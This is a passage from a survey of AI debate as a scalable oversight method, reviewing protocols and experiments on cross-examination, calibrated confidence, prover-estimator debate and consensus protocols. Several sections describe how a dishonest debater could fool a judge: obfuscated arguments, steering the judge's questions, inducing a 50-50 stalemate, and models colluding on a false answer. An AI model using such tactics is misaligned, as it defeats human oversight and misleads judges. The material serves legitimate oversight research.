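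A copy of the debater from just after the concession could answer questions about what the concession implies. If Bob now believes that the second pile keeps equal items, he should also say that the program returns both 3s from 3, 1, 3. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that writes similar questions, although it checks explanations instead of concessions. The system breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, writes yes-or-no questions based on them, and works out how a consistent model would answer. It then asks the model these questions and looks for answers that don't match.

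A concession could pass all these tests and still be wrong, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training might also produce a model whose copies all give the same false answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggests letting debaters examine the internal workings of an opponent's earlier copies for signs of deception. That might detect consistent deception, if the tools for doing so are good enough.

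### Questions from the judge

Judges can question debaters too, but experiments haven't shown much benefit. Khan and colleagues found that human judges had identical accuracy whether they only read the debate transcript or could also question either side after each round. This surprised the researchers, since questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. Perhaps the opponent was already attacking the points that mattered. In consultancy, where there is no opponent, the judges' most common error was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultancies that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026 also included questions from a judge, and they didn't make people more accurate either.

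Questioning a consultant seems to help judges most when the consultant lies poorly. With GPT-4 as the consultant in a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught it in clumsy lies or got it to make good arguments for the other side. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. A newer model would probably be harder to catch than GPT-4.

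Letting judges ask a few questions may even be worse than letting them ask none. The 2026 forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates on 106 questions about invented countries. Judges who could put a limited number of yes-or-no questions to a reliable source were less accurate on average than judges who could ask nothing. They may have given too much weight to the few facts they had checked. The source wasn't one of the debaters, so this experiment doesn't directly test cross-examination.

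A debater's answers can also influence what the judge asks next. If each question has at most a 50% chance of letting a false claim through, whatever has happened so far, then a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten questions. But if Alice can lead the judge towards questions she can answer, her chances on the later ones may be much better than 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires the limit to hold after every possible conversation, and makes a separate allowance for people who carry out a check incorrectly. Putting each question to a fresh copy of Alice would make it harder for her to steer the judge, because no copy would know what the judge had already asked.

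## Reporting uncertainty instead of defending an answer

Cross-examination helps Bob once he knows roughly where Alice's argument goes wrong, but in the OpenAI physics debates, the honest debater often didn't know. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps contain errors, and neither can tell which.

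The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Bob says that it has smaller prime factors. He applies a quick test that detects such numbers without finding their factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of her claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. He can honestly say only that her argument is wrong somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof.

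Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular case to cause trouble. A judge can learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, so Alice's failure to find a flaw counts against her more than Bob's failure counts against him. Judges in their physics debates had no such information about which debater's task was harder.

Alice can build an argument like this for any false conclusion F. She picks a statement A with an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives her four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. Bob has no better chance of finding it unless he knows whether the statements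 she chose are true.

The judge can't distrust every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long and fragile. If an argument has a hundred independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw in it. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

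One reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is the suspicious kind. The researchers agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob's reasons might come from an intuition about physics problems that he couldn't justify to a judge.

### Confidence in each point

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that debaters state how confident they are in each point when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. If Alice says she is 60% confident in a point, Bob gains nothing by showing that it might be false.

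This rule alone doesn't stop an obfuscated argument. Alice can put each of her 1,024 claims at 99.9% without overstating any of them, since all but one are true, but she then overstates the chance that they are all true together. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted debaters to give each probability assuming the earlier answers were right. For example, Bob might give each of two claims a 50% chance of being true, but give the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This lets him express exactly what he knows, which is that one of the two claims is wrong.

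Stated confidence also needs to be scored differently. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. Alice's number will look better when the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible will exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state their real confidence.

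The Brier score is a simple rule of this kind. It charges a penalty of

(*y* − *p*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Here are the penalties for three reports about a claim that has a 60% chance of being true:

| Report | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
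| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |

The 95% report does better than the honest one three times in five, but its failures are so expensive that it does worse on average. If the real chance is *t*, the average penalty is

(*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *t*. Of any two reports, the one closer to *t* costs less. An honest 60% therefore beats a claimed 95% as long as the real chance is below 77.5%, the midpoint between them.

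The Brier score barely penalizes small exaggerations near certainty. If a debater should report 98% but reports 99.99%, its average penalty rises only from 0.0196 to 0.0200. Barnes and Christiano chose a rule equivalent to a logarithmic score, where the penalty is −log of the probability the debater gave to what happened. Under that rule, the same exaggeration raises the average penalty from 0.098 to 0.184. Obfuscated arguments depend on errors with a chance of about one in a thousand, so the logarithmic rule suits them better. Either rule works only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim is true.

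### A judge who can decline to decide

The judge, too, can report uncertainty. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates in which the judge gives a level of confidence instead of a verdict. If the judge is 75% sure of Alice's answer, Alice gets a small reward and Bob gets a small penalty. If Alice has argued better than Bob but hasn't fully made her case, the judge may stay at 50-50. Many debates might then end without an answer, which the speaker accepts as long as the answers that do emerge are right.

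An audience member asked what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong and neither finds the counterargument. The speaker replied that the judge must check the evidence and logic instead of relying on the opponent to raise every objection, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. This requirement protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also rules out sound ones that are too long to check.

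Letting the judge stay at 50-50 also gives a losing debater something to aim for. Suppose the reward runs from −1 to +1 in proportion to the judge's confidence. If Bob is losing and the judge gives his answer only a 10% chance, he can expect −0.8. If he confuses the judge into staying at 50-50, he gets 0. He can do this by making Alice's answer doubtful, without making his own believable, and it may be enough to say that hers is wrong somewhere.

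People's confidence after a debate is some evidence of whether they are right. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judgments were more reliable, and that judges who started out less confident gained more from the debate. But in the New York University experiments, according to the talk, judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions even after months of practice.

AI judges seem to rarely report that they are too uncertain to rule. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used methods from wargaming to test panels of AI judges. In 1,511 rulings, no judge's confidence fell low enough to count as an abstention. Disagreement within a panel was no substitute for stated doubt, because it was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with whether the panel's ruling flipped.

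*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave model judges explicit labels for conflicting and insufficient evidence. The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail and demonstrated it three times. On 150 claims that the dataset's annotators had labelled conflicting, a panel of three judges still chose "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer models judging alone did so at rates from 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but was less clear for patients with lung disease who wore N95 masks for long periods. The panel rejected the claim with 96% confidence.

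The judges had sometimes noticed the conflict. When Xu asked two of them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed, they said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. One possible explanation for why they took a side anyway is that training usually scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so models learn to guess. Xu didn't test this explanation. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence.

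An exchange between models can also help decide which questions to leave unanswered. *Trust but Verify* (2026) does this by having a verifier challenge a prover. The method assumes that the prover defends its honest best answer, and a strategic prover can make the resulting signal useless or even reverse it. Debate rules can't depend on debaters being honest in this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

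*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol that rewards Bob for giving accurate probabilities, so he never has to locate the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

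1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces one combination, which implies an answer to the claim. Alice's reward is the gap between that answer and Bob's earlier probability. She gains if the gap is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other.
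5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The draw in step 4 means that Alice can gain when Bob contradicts himself. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance and then gives subclaim probabilities that imply 80%. If Alice said that 20% was too low, she gains 0.6 on average, before the weighting for that round.

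Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, and Alice picks one for a human to settle. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero.

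If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, Bob loses 0.1 every time he makes the same report. He now loses by saying "it's wrong somewhere" only when that is false, even though he never says where the error is.

With a thousand subclaims, however, the false report would cost him only 0.001. He could deny a true conclusion by casting a tiny doubt on every step. The protocol therefore guarantees Alice a reward only for stable arguments. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, in any pattern. An argument is ρ-stable if

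P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

for every ε. If an argument needs all of its *q* subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*. A claim that most studies support a drug is much sturdier. If two thirds of studies support it, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4.

Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so what Alice gains when she finally catches Bob outweighs anything she lost earlier. With *d* levels of subclaims, the protocol has two guarantees:

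- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1), plus an error he can shrink with more computation.

The second guarantee holds even for unstable, obfuscated arguments. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims, but each extra subclaim multiplies the computation he needs by roughly eight. Training should therefore push Alice towards right answers, though the signal may be weak, since an Alice who is always right earns about 0.004 per debate when ρ is 4 and there are three levels.

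The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on the outcome of any single debate. The second guarantee also requires Bob to adapt to Alice's current strategy, so the paper recommends training Bob several times for every update to Alice. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem.

When Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses on average even if she is right. The paper accepts this because the judge cannot tell her sound unstable argument from an unsound one. In the sorting dispute, this rules out a case built from separate claims about individual lists. Such a case is as unstable as an argument can be, because a program that fails on even one list is incorrect. Alice would need overlapping evidence or a computer-checkable proof. The paper suggests such proofs for mathematical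 subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

### Picking a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found that Bob doesn't need to estimate anything. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

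Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim holds if most papers do. If she is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules therefore let him reject the argument without checking any papers.

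For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates a weight for each subclaim and picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. He chooses the weights so that any set of mistakes that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the overall total as small as possible. That smallest total is the same ρ as before. If Alice's conclusion is false, her mistakes have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob finds a mistake with probability at least 1/ρ.

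Over *d* levels, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim splits into 99, checking everything would mean checking nearly a million claims.

Unlike the earlier protocol, this one works on each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgment without knowing anything about how that judgment works. Both protocols make fragile arguments lose even if they are sound, which is close to what Barnes and Christiano concluded a judge should do.

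### A trained test

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions about long stories from QuALITY. Both debaters started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, using the Brier score to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's labels. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

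Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily falling. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the story. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to settle. An estimator that always gives 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so it avoids large penalties but gives the judge no information.

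Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in training, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Their prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show what behavior the incentives would produce. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates shallow and their rewards noisy, and they didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment does show that a protocol built on probabilities for subclaims needs models that can write sensible subclaims and judge them better than chance. They suggest first training the estimator separately on carefully chosen subclaims, which seems a reasonable way to meet that condition.

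### How confident debaters are

Models tend to be badly overconfident when they debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to about 100.

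| Condition | First bet | Last bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

By the end of debates between different models, the two sides' bets on winning added up to about 167 on average. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Debaters became more confident after reading their opponent's arguments, although at least one side should usually have become less confident.

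Prompting each debater to consider why its opponent might win cut the rise to about three points. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

These bets were about who would win, not what was true, and the policy questions had no correct answers. The AI judges often disagreed and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably tell who had won. Their main finding doesn't depend on knowing who won, because two opponents can't both be likely to win.

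Newer studies of models discussing questions with known answers found similar problems. *CRAwDAD* (2025) paired two reasoning models on questions about cause and effect, and their stated confidence never fell below 60%. Models that changed their answers usually became more confident. The increase was sometimes justified, since discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

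*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence on hard arithmetic problems but got only 14.4% of them right. Reporting 98.1% every time would give an average Brier penalty of 0.82, over three times the penalty for always reporting 50%. Confidence also predicted correctness less well after discussion than after each model reviewed its own work alone. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence.

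It isn't clear how much correcting debaters' confidence scores would help. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that removing a step that calibrated these scores didn't consistently make debaters' answers less accurate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) goes further and trains models with rewards for accurate confidence and for making good use of other models' confidence. Without something like this, a debater's stated confidence of 95% may be very weak evidence that its answer is right, and its failure to report uncertainty may be even weaker evidence.

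### Paying for a joint uncertainty report

If Alice and Bob both find that they can't settle a question, a zero-sum verdict discourages them from saying so, just as it discourages concessions. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can justify that ignorance. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Bob could defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

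They also described a debate about who would win a board game, in which the debaters can play only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long for them to settle who would win. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If the game is still going after 100 moves, she has shown that her ignorance was justified.

With a joint report, nobody is left to make this challenge, so the payment itself has to discourage an easy exit. The Brier score suggests how large it should be. Let each debater earn 1 minus its penalty. Someone who puts a claim at *t* and says so can expect 1 − *t*(1 − *t*), which is lowest at 50%, where it is 0.75. The table shows who would prefer a fixed payment for a joint report:

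| Payment for a joint report | Who prefers it |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Nobody |
| 0.75 | Nobody, but a debater at exactly 50% loses nothing by taking it |
| 0.80 | Anyone between about 28% and 72% |
| 0.85 | Anyone between about 18% and 82% |

Setting the reward for a joint report at 0.75 therefore gives it the same score as any other honest statement of 50%. A lower reward would penalize debaters for admitting real ignorance, and a higher one would give them a reason to hide what they know.

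Debaters may still have too little reason to work out a hard answer. If Bob could find the answer with a long calculation, his score would rise from 0.75 to 1, so he would do the work only if the effort mattered less to him than the 0.25 gain. Raising the stakes on hard questions would help, as would scoring each debater by the other's penalty minus its own. Two debaters who both say 50% would then get nothing. If Bob did the calculation while Alice stayed at 50%, he would gain 0.25 and she would lose 0.25, so neither could safely settle for 50% when the other might do the work. This score is zero-sum, but each debater still does best by reporting its true confidence, because its report doesn't affect the other's penalty. Barnes and Christiano describe their own rule in similar terms, as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

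The harder problem is that an overseer can't score a report on a question nobody has settled. Irving and colleagues noted that an overseer would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but might not notice when they failed to admit it. Mixing in questions with known answers would help with both, as long as the debaters couldn't recognise them. The overseer could also offer a third debater a reward for settling the question in a way the judge can check. If the third debater fails, the joint report becomes more credible, though a copy of the first two would probably fail where they did.

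In a useful joint report, the debaters would also state what they are unsure about. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob is almost certain of the answer and unsure only about which of Alice's claims is false. If he could report only that he was unsure, he would have to leave out the answer, which is the most important thing he knows. A dishonest Alice would not join him in reporting uncertainty if she expected her argument to win. Joint reports can therefore reveal ignorance that the debaters share, but dealing with obfuscated arguments still requires rules that make fragile arguments lose.

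## Protocols in which debaters work towards agreement

Alice and Bob wouldn't need to report shared uncertainty if they could settle their disagreement themselves. In two recent protocols, models try to do this. In Disagreement Resolution, each model can adopt the other's answer, and the judge receives whatever they settle on. In collaborative debate, the debaters still take two sides, but each is asked to accept the other's sound points and supply missing evidence. Both protocols drop the zero-sum contest that was meant to keep debaters honest, so we need some other reason to expect the models to reach the right answer.

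### Double crux

Disagreement Resolution adapts double crux, a technique for conversations between people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for another statement B that they also disagree about. Each of them must be willing to change their mind about A if they change their mind about B.

CFAR's example is a disagreement over school uniforms. One person favours them because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other doubts that they do. If both would change their minds about uniforms on learning that they were wrong about this effect, they can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence on whether the effect exists.

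The two people now agree that A is true exactly when B is, because the one who believes A accepts that A is false if B is false, and the one who denies A accepts that A is true if B is true. This helps only if B is easier to check than A, so CFAR recommends looking for a B that is more concrete than A, and searching again if B is still too vague to test.

The double crux of the sorting dispute is whether the second pile takes equal items or only larger ones. Bob thinks it takes only larger ones, so the program loses repeated values. He would drop that claim if the pile also took equal items, and Alice would accept it if the pile didn't. They can settle the dispute by reading one comparison in the code.

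Bob can find this crux quickly if Alice tells him which line her confidence depends on. In an ordinary argument she has a reason not to tell him, because he would know where to attack. CFAR therefore requires both sides to act in good faith and want to find the truth, and warns that a request for underlying reasons "sounds like a trap" to someone who feels attacked.

Some disagreements have no double crux. CFAR mentions people who each have about eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. Likewise, someone who believes a claim because 66 of 99 papers support it won't change their mind over any one paper.

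### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a protocol for models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They call the models consultants, and the protocol has five steps:

1. Two models separately answer a multiple-choice question and give their reasons.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists the points on which they conflict and says whose argument is stronger on each, or that neither is convincing.
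3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until their answers match, up to five times.
5. The judge reads both models' final reasoning and gives an answer, which may overrule an agreement.

The list in step 2 is looser than a double crux because the models aren't asked whether losing a particular point would change their answers. Alice and Bob could list a disagreement about how fast the program runs, which has no bearing on whether it loses repeated values. CFAR also advises people to write down their own cruxes before hearing the other person's, but these models look for conflicts only after reading each other's arguments.

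One test question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and pointed to 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. In a debate with fixed sides, GPT-4o called Claude's solution valid but kept defending 6 to the end. Under Disagreement Resolution, which lets debaters switch sides, it could have switched once it noticed the missing 7. The judge chose 3/7 under both protocols.

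When exactly one model starts with the right answer, each round has four possible results, because the two models decide at the same time:

| Model with the right answer | Model with the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | Adopts the other's | They agree on the right answer |
| Adopts the other's | Keeps its answer | They agree on the wrong answer |
| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | They still disagree |
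| Adopts the other's | Adopts the other's | They swap answers and still disagree |

The discussion can end in three ways. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on the right answer "truth-consensus", agreement on the wrong answer an "agreement trap", and disagreement between the models after the last round "disagreement collapse". A debate with fixed sides always ends in disagreement collapse.

The judge's accuracy is then approximately

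(1 − *a*)*R* + (1 − *d*)*qD*

where *R* is the probability that the models agree on the right answer and *D* the probability that they never agree. If they never agree, the judge picks the right one of their two answers with probability *q*. The other two terms are small: *a* is the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and *d* the chance that it picks an answer neither model gave. Agreement on a wrong answer adds almost nothing, because the judge would have to overrule both models to be right.

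If *a* and *d* are negligible, accuracy is *R* + *qD*. In a debate with fixed sides *D* is 1, so accuracy is just *q*, which is about one half for a judge who can't follow the arguments. Assuming *q* is the same under both protocols, Disagreement Resolution does better when

*R* / (1 − *D*) > *q*

The left side is how often the models are right when they agree, so the protocol beats debate if the models' agreements are more reliable than the judge's verdicts.

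### Accuracy on disputed questions

Jiang and colleagues drew questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level questions. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept the 620 questions on which a pair disagreed and one model was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could see the whole question but could not answer it themselves. Earlier experiments found the least benefit from debate under these conditions.

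The table gives the judge's accuracy, except in the last row.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement Resolution beat Debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and eight of those gains were too large to attribute to chance. Most of the improvement came from GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did slightly better when they read arguments from two consultants who had never talked to each other.

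The advantage also disappeared with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by their unaided accuracy, using only the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. Even the strongest judges here were weak by current standards, since the additional judge was GPT-4.

An overseer who always took the better consultant's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than with any of the protocols. The overseer would need to know which model is better, but could find out from questions with known answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the protocols, because one model in each pair was right on nearly two thirds of the disputed questions. Jiang and colleagues also tried a balanced sample in which each model was right about half the time, so always trusting the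 same one would have scored about 50%. On this sample, debate averaged about 42% and Disagreement Resolution about 59%, so discussion did help the models find out which of them was right.

The discussion didn't help on the hardest questions. On the balanced sample from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude led their judges to the right answer only 34% to 36% of the time, depending on the judge, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

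### What the judge did

Jiang and colleagues present the judge as a verifier of whatever the models agree on. They instructed it to check that the shared reasoning was sound and to choose another answer if it wasn't. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those agreed answers were wrong.

The models agreed on all but 12 questions, so the judge had almost no effect on the result. This explains why accuracy hardly depended on which judge Jiang and colleagues used. It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can verify an agreement. Simply reporting the models' shared answer would have been about as accurate.

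It also suggests why discussion did so badly on the full set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4o and Claude, it was right 38.6% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 58.0% after reading independent consultants. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long exchange may be harder for the judge to follow. But the judge approved nearly every agreement, so it is more likely that the models had agreed on wrong answers. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes from right to wrong, so the outcome depended largely on Claude. Models that switch this readily may be conforming instead of responding to evidence.

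### A guarantee that needs good calibration

Jiang and colleagues prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if both models are well calibrated. They measure calibration with the Brier penalty, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Suppose a model chooses an answer whenever it gives that answer at least a 50% chance. Each mistake then costs it a penalty of at least 0.25, so an average penalty of β means that it is wrong at most 4β of the time. With two models, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 8β, which gives

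*R* ≥ 1 − 8β

where β is the larger of their two penalties.

β has to be below 1/16, or 0.0625, to guarantee that the models do better than a judge who guesses between two answers. The experiment couldn't meet this condition because Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75%. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have had a penalty of 0.0625.

The penalties were between 0.07 and 0.14 when a model ended a round with the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it ended with the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would have received penalties of 0.06 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth and badly calibrated when they moved away from it. A simpler explanation is that the models were highly confident most of the time, whether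 right or wrong.

The theorem also depends on the consultants being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would cause similar problems in a debate. That comparison seems too favorable to their protocol, because in a debate the judge hears someone argue against the dishonest model until the end. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest model could hold its position until a partner as flexible as GPT-4o conceded, and the judge would then hear no objection. Two dishonest models could also deliberately agree on a false answer.

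They also argue that following the truth is the most efficient way for models to resolve a disagreement. But giving in is just as quick when the other model is wrong. On 126 questions, Jiang and colleagues tested how much the models' attitude matters by telling one of them either to seek agreement or to resist it. The judge got between 84 and 86 right in every version. Perhaps the models' habits of keeping or switching answers matter more than what they are told to value.

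### Collaborative debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) proposed a protocol that leaves more for the judge to do, in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, a paper they revised in 2026. They compare three forms of debate, which they define by what the debaters want:

| Form | Aim of each debater | Reward in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Make the judge choose its answer | Probability that the judge does so |
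| Consensus-seeking | Reach agreement | Probability that the two answers match |
| Collaborative | Give the judge new information about the truth | Amount of information its message adds about the right answer |

In collaborative debate, two models first answer separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final and there is no debate. Otherwise each is assigned an answer to defend, and its instructions ask it to:

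- name two to four tests that would settle the question, and apply them to both sides
- quote its evidence, which a program checks for exact matches with the source
- state the other debater's strongest correct point, and either accept it or say where it stops applying
- name one way its own argument might fail
- give a final answer and its confidence in it.

The judge then reads the exchange and decides. In the sorting dispute, Bob would propose running 3, 1, 3 through the program. If both 3s came out, he would have to admit that Alice was right about the second pile. Such an admission is a partial concession, although the instructions also let him end with a different answer from the one he defended.

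Chen and colleagues tested the three forms mainly on RealMistake, a benchmark in which a model decides whether another model's response contains an error. There were 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether questions were answerable.

Scores are on a measure called F2:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

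*P* is the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and *R* is the share of errors the system flags. F2 gives more weight to *R* because missing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows averages over ten runs, with scores multiplied by 100. The first debater's model also served as the judge.

| Debaters | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
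|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. Its lead over consensus-seeking debate was only 0.6 to 2.6 points, but was consistent enough across runs that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better single model in three of the four rows and 1.5 points lower in the other. The gains don't seem to come from extra computation alone, because asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer soon stopped helping.

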